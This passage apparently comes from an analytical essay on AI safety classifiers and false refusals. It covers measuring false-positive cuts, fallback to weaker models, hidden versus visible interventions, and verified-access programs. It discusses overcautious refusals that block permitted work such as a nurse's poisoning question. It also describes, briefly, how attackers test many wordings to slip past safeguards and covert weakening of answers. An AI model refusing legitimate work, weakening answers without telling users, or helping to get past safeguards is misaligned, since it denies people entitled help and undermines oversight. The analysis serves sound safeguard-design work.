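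The 60% reduction for Fable 5.1 is even harder to interpret, because part of it came from the new permission to search for software vulnerabilities. It is also unclear whether the figure covers only false positives. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a reduction in false positives, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* says some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, which would include correct ones. Axios also mentions 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, which is probably the August reduction rather than a further one.

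Anthropic had commercial reasons to reduce interventions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. These commercial reasons are grounds to ask for detection rates as well, though they don't make the improvement less real.

A developer can separate the three causes by running the old and new systems on the same labelled requests. The first step is to set aside the requests that the new rules reclassify, and count how many of them are no longer blocked. On the rest, the developer adjusts the new classifier's threshold until it catches as much misuse as the old one did. Any drop in false positives at that point is due to a better classifier. Moving to the threshold actually in use then shows the effect of leniency. Suppose a security test had 100 blocks before an update and 40 after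 it:

| Cause | Blocks removed | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability searches now allowed | 35 | Attackers can get this help too |
| Better classifier | 15 | None |
| More lenient threshold | 10 | The classifier misses more |

In this invented example, the headline figure is 60%, but only a quarter of the improvement comes from greater accuracy.

The test needs enough harmful requests to reveal a loss of protection. If the developer tests each version on a different set of requests, they need about 430 per version to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 90%. Testing both versions on the same requests usually takes fewer, because the developer can count the requests that only the old version caught.

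## Deciding what happens after a flag, and for whom

However well an operator tunes a stack, it will still flag some benign requests, and the harm this does depends partly on what the user gets next. If the stack wrongly flags a share P of benign requests and each wrong flag costs the user an average loss L, then:

average cost per benign request = P × L

If 0.5% of benign requests are wrongly flagged and each false flag loses the user 20 minutes, the average loss is 6 seconds per benign request. Cutting the loss per false flag to 3 minutes lowers the average to 0.9 seconds, as would a classifier with 85% fewer false positives. Operators can often reduce the time lost per flag sooner than they can improve the classifier, because it doesn't require new training data.

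### Five ways to handle a flag

When a classifier wrongly flags the nurse's question about ricin, the stack can refuse to answer. It can also use fallback, which sends the question to a less capable model, or give a partial answer that lists the symptoms but leaves out how the poison works. It can ask her for context, such as her job and her reason for asking, or hold the question until a human reviewer has read it.

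The table compares these responses for 1,000 flagged requests, of which 950 are benign and 50 harmful. All inputs are illustrative assumptions that an operator should replace with measurements.

| Response | Assumed result for a benign request | Average loss | User time lost | Harmful requests the stronger model answers in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user spends 20 minutes finding the answer elsewhere | 20 min | 317 hours | 0 |
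| Human review | The wait costs 10 minutes, and reviewers wrongly reject 5% | 11 min | 174 hours | 3 |
| Partial answer | It is enough for half of users, and the rest lose 20 minutes | 10 min | 158 hours | 0 |
| Request for context | Explaining takes 2 minutes, and the stack then answers 80% | 6 min | 95 hours | 25 |
| Fallback | Reading the weaker answer costs 1 minute, and it is enough for 90% | 3 min | 48 hours | 0 |

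Fallback loses users the least time here, but only because the weaker model's answer is usually good enough. If it were good enough for only 20% of users, the average loss would be 17 minutes and the total 269 hours. Asking for context would then save users 174 hours compared with fallback, but would result in 25 full answers to harmful requests. That would be worthwhile only if each of those answers did less harm than seven hours of lost time, which is unlikely for a working exploit.

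The table is based on the assumption that half of the people with harmful requests get through by inventing a reason, since anyone can claim to be a nurse. Asking for context works better when the missing information is technical. For example, a programmer's answer about which system a script will run on may show that the task is routine.

Human review is slow and expensive. At five minutes per flag, reviewing 1,000 flagged requests would take 83 hours of staff time, on top of the users' losses. A nurse treating a poisoned child can't wait for a reviewer. A partial answer arrives immediately, but it should state what it leaves out, or the nurse may mistake a short list of symptoms for a complete one.

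Fallback also sends the 50 harmful requests to the weaker model, so it is suitable only if the operator can accept what an attacker might get from that model. An operator with a single model can't use fallback.

When the weaker model answers a benign request, that request no longer counts as a false refusal, so a refusal budget does not limit how often the stack uses fallback, and handovers need a separate limit. Under the table's assumptions, a stack that flagged ten times as many benign requests but used fallback would burden users 50% more than one that refused the original number.

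### How Fable 5 hands over a request

Anthropic argued at Fable 5's launch that an answer from an Opus model is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a classifier blocks a request in the company's apps, the app runs it again on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Opus 5 handles blocked questions about biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 handles those about cybersecurity attack techniques.

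The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the classifier wrongly flags the third request in a conversation of 40, a user who doesn't switch back gets the weaker model for that request and the 37 after it. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still part of the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic recommends editing the earlier message first.

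Editing works only if the user wrote the text that caused the flag, but the classifiers also check saved memories, files, search results and content from connected tools. This supports Mike Famulare's theory that the names of his disease databases caused Fable 5 to hand over "hello!", but doesn't prove it.

Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to another model themselves. Opus has its own safeguards, so the nurse gets no answer only if Fable 5's classifiers flag her question and Opus then blocks it too. As in a cascade, the chance of this depends on how often both sets of safeguards are wrong about the same request.

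If a classifier blocks an API request and the developer hasn't set up a fallback, Anthropic returns status code 200, which normally means success, and a field giving the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only the status code could treat the blocked request as completed. Developers should check the stop reason and record which model wrote each answer.

A wrong flag can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for requests about biology, distillation and frontier AI development that it blocks before the model writes anything, and charges separately for the Opus answer. The company says that charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the user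 pays for the input and the text already written.

### When the weaker model is not enough

Listing poisoning symptoms doesn't require the most capable model, so the nurse loses little when Opus answers her. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 with fallback scored only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's main index. The difference can be much larger on hard scientific work. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 completed 52.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research on a computer, while Opus 5 completed 29.0%.

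Anthropic also sells the same underlying model under two names with different safeguards, and comparing their scores measures more directly what fallback fails to recover. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though Opus models took over the tasks that its safeguards stopped. If the safeguards stopped a tenth of the tasks, that five-point gap would mean the success rate on those tasks fell by about 50 percentage points.

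The gap can also be small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives Terminal-Bench-Science scores of 75.3% for that later model and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. Either the safeguards stopped few of the tasks or Opus could do most of those they stopped.

Fallback helps least with tasks that only the stronger model can do, and these are often the tasks the safeguards exist to control. At launch, Anthropic gave the example of predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Its Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models. This ability could help people who develop gene therapies, but also people who want to design dangerous viruses. A gene therapist who needs it will gain little from even a well-written Opus answer. To help such users, the operator has to change the policy or find out who they are.

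### Telling users about an intervention

Anthropic at first did not tell users when its safeguard on frontier AI development weakened Fable 5's answers. Willison reported that by 11 June 2026, two days after the launch, the company had agreed to make the safeguard visible and had told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Developers using the programming interface would also receive a reason for each refusal.

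Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Anthropic kept a narrow version, which also covers tasks such as designing chips for machine learning, according to its help page.

The main argument for hiding an intervention is that attackers learn how to avoid visible ones. Someone who tries 20 wordings, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through, has an 88% chance that at least one works. The attacker can see immediately which wordings got past a visible safeguard, but has to check the quality of all 20 answers to find out which got past a hidden one. That could take days if each answer is a design for a training system.

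This is why Anthropic expected fewer false positives from a hidden safeguard. Hidden safeguards were also quicker to build, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly.

But a hidden false positive can do far more damage than a visible one. A researcher who sees a notice can reword the request, use another model or complain. One who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may spend days looking for a bug or abandon a good idea. If secrecy reduces the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.02% but raises the average time lost per false positive from 3 minutes to 2 hours, the average time lost per benign request quadruples.

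Secrecy also gives people reason to suspect every bad answer, even if their requests were never flagged. The operator learns less about false positives, because nobody reports one they can't see. Secrecy also gives less protection against a well-funded laboratory than against a student, because the laboratory can test the code it receives or compare answers from several accounts.

These drawbacks make hidden weakening a poor choice for a product that people rely on, and operators have other ways to make probing harder. They can tell users that a safeguard intervened without revealing the score or threshold, and log suspicious patterns without changing the answers. Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does for those about frontier AI development, makes it more expensive to try hundreds of wordings, but honest users pay too.

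### Why identity checks can justify looser safeguards

A request to test a company's defences reads the same whether or not the company agreed to the test. Verified access addresses this by checking the user's identity and purpose.

In the earlier example of a security classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate, about a third of the flags were correct. If checks on users reduce harmful requests from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, only about 1 flag in 210 is correct. Blocking every flagged request is much harder to justify for these vetted users, and the operator can reasonably raise the threshold or review flags afterwards.

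### Anthropic's programs

The *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic describes them as follows:

| Tier | Work covered | Who may apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
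| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

Reviews for Red Team Access currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence that someone else can check. An established testing firm can submit a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers certified in offensive security, and a recent work sample or client reference.

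The program loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards and Anthropic's usage policy still apply in every tier, and the company prohibits some activities for everyone, including extortion and mass destruction of data. It also warns that the model may still refuse, and classifiers may still block, work that an approved user's tier allows.

If the model refuses 2% of a security worker's benign requests and a cybersecurity classifier independently flags 20%, a veto stack refuses 21.6%. Removing all of the classifier's flags would lower that to 2%. But a security worker at a genetics company could still have benign requests refused, because the biology classifiers would continue to check the files she works on.

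In exchange, participants must let Anthropic retain their data, with exceptions for some organisations, and people may review requests that its automated systems flag. Some of the checking therefore happens after the answer instead of before it. An honest user gets the answer immediately, but the operator may discover misuse too late to prevent it.

Biologists had no comparable program when Fable 5 launched. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company had enrolled the first participants in one.

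This became the *Life Sciences Verification Program*, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It gives participants a Mythos model with safeguards meant for professional research and development, and all other safeguards stay in place. In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for participants, but the later wording suggests that it replaced them with looser ones, so some false refusals probably remain. Life scientists can now apply, and the company describes the model as available to vetted organisations.

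### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained further for security work. By August, many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI then expanded the program under the name Daybreak, with two tiers, Blue and Red.

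Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. It reduces refusals on several general models, including GPT-6 Sol. Individuals can apply if they are at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and is open only to organisations. They also get access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, and can seek separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

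Blue access loosens the safeguards on only some models. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra for individuals with Blue access, and on the later GPT-6.2 Astra for everyone without Red access. A verified independent researcher may therefore have to choose between a stronger model that refuses more and a weaker one that refuses less. Fallback automates a similar choice for Fable 5 users.

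Most of OpenAI's existing safeguards and all of its usage policies still apply under Blue, and some safeguards can block approved users even under Red. OpenAI describes Blue as providing "more precise safeguards" but doesn't say whether Blue changes the model's own refusals, the monitor around the model or both. Operators who buy access should therefore measure the difference on their own benign prompts.

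The looser settings are also off by default. An administrator has to enable them for particular users or projects, and in the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, users have to turn them on themselves. This limits accidental use, but an approved user may still be refused because someone forgot to turn the settings on.

OpenAI has separate programs for biology. One is the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

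### People who are hard to verify

Institutions have registration numbers, accreditations and public records, while an independent researcher may have only a passport and a history of good work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, so a retired virologist who works alone cannot meet either requirement, even if she understands the risks well.

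Computer security students face a related problem. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires proof of experience, which people learning to write exploits don't have yet. Their university could apply, but the tier is limited to a named team of at most 75 people and requires background checks, so it isn't practical for a large class.

Anthropic also considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. A hospital's security team could therefore be denied access because of its country's laws. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only US organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working to include others.

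Both companies offer some access to individuals. Anthropic accepts independent researchers and bug bounty hunters into Defense Access, and aims to decide within two days. Users don't need approval to have its general models review code and fix known problems. OpenAI has tried to reach more people than Anthropic did at first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to make its tools more widely available for defence.

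These replies are reasonable for defensive security work. They are much less help to independent penetration testers, who can't apply to either company's offensive tier as individuals, or to biologists without an institution. Blocking these people may still be right if the possible harm is severe enough, but the operator should account for the legitimate work this prevents instead of assuming that verification lets it through.

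An average can hide the false refusals that unverified users still face. Suppose 80% of security workers get verified and, using the earlier rates, their false refusal rate falls from 21.6% to 2%. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the average for the profession drops to 5.9%, although the rate for the other 20% is still 21.6%. The operator may also feel less pressure to improve the general classifier once its most influential critics have access. Measuring false refusals separately for verified and unverified users would reveal both problems.

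### Time, privacy and stolen accounts

Applying for verified access takes many users more time than it will ever save them. If an application takes three hours and each false refusal wastes 20 minutes, approval has to prevent nine false refusals to make up for the time spent applying. If a fallback reduces the loss to 3 minutes, approval has to prevent 60. A penetration tester might run into that many in a week, but a nurse probably never will, so verified access can't replace better classifiers for people who are blocked only occasionally.

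The checks also require personal information. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Individual OpenAI users must give up password sign-in and standard email recovery, and OpenAI warns that they may be unable to recover their accounts if they lose all their keys.

Data retention can also drive away legitimate users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days. Anthropic's answer is a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. The system is intended for enterprises, so it does little for a freelance researcher who has promised a client confidentiality.

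The companies ask for this information partly because criminals can steal or misuse an approved account. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being stolen or misused. The chance that this happens to at least one account in a year is 9.5% with 100 accounts and 63% with 1,000. Approving more users therefore gives attackers more opportunities, even if every applicant is honest when approved.

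Limits on what each account can do reduce the damage. Anthropic requires company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant sign-in for its higher tiers, and it can withdraw access. Both companies forbid users from passing access to customers without separate approval. An employee with legitimate access could still misuse it, so the operator has to keep some safeguards in place and check what approved users do. Tiers help because an operator can give many people limited capabilities and check a smaller group more thoroughly for the rest.

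### What is known about enrolment and results

Neither company's program pages report how many people are enrolled, what share of applications is approved, how often approved users still get false refusals or how often they have misused their access.

The available numbers describe plans or related programs. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* reported that OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but this is an aim, not a member count. Anthropic announced an extension of Project Glasswing, its earlier access program for defenders, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic has mentioned only the "first participants" in its life sciences program.

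Public evidence therefore doesn't show how much verified access reduces false refusals, or whether it increases misuse. An operator could measure the reduction by running the same hard benign prompts through an account before and after approval. To see whom the program leaves out, the operator should also record rejected and abandoned applications by country, profession and type of applicant. People who never apply won't appear in those records, so the operator would need to survey users whose work the safeguards have repeatedly blocked.
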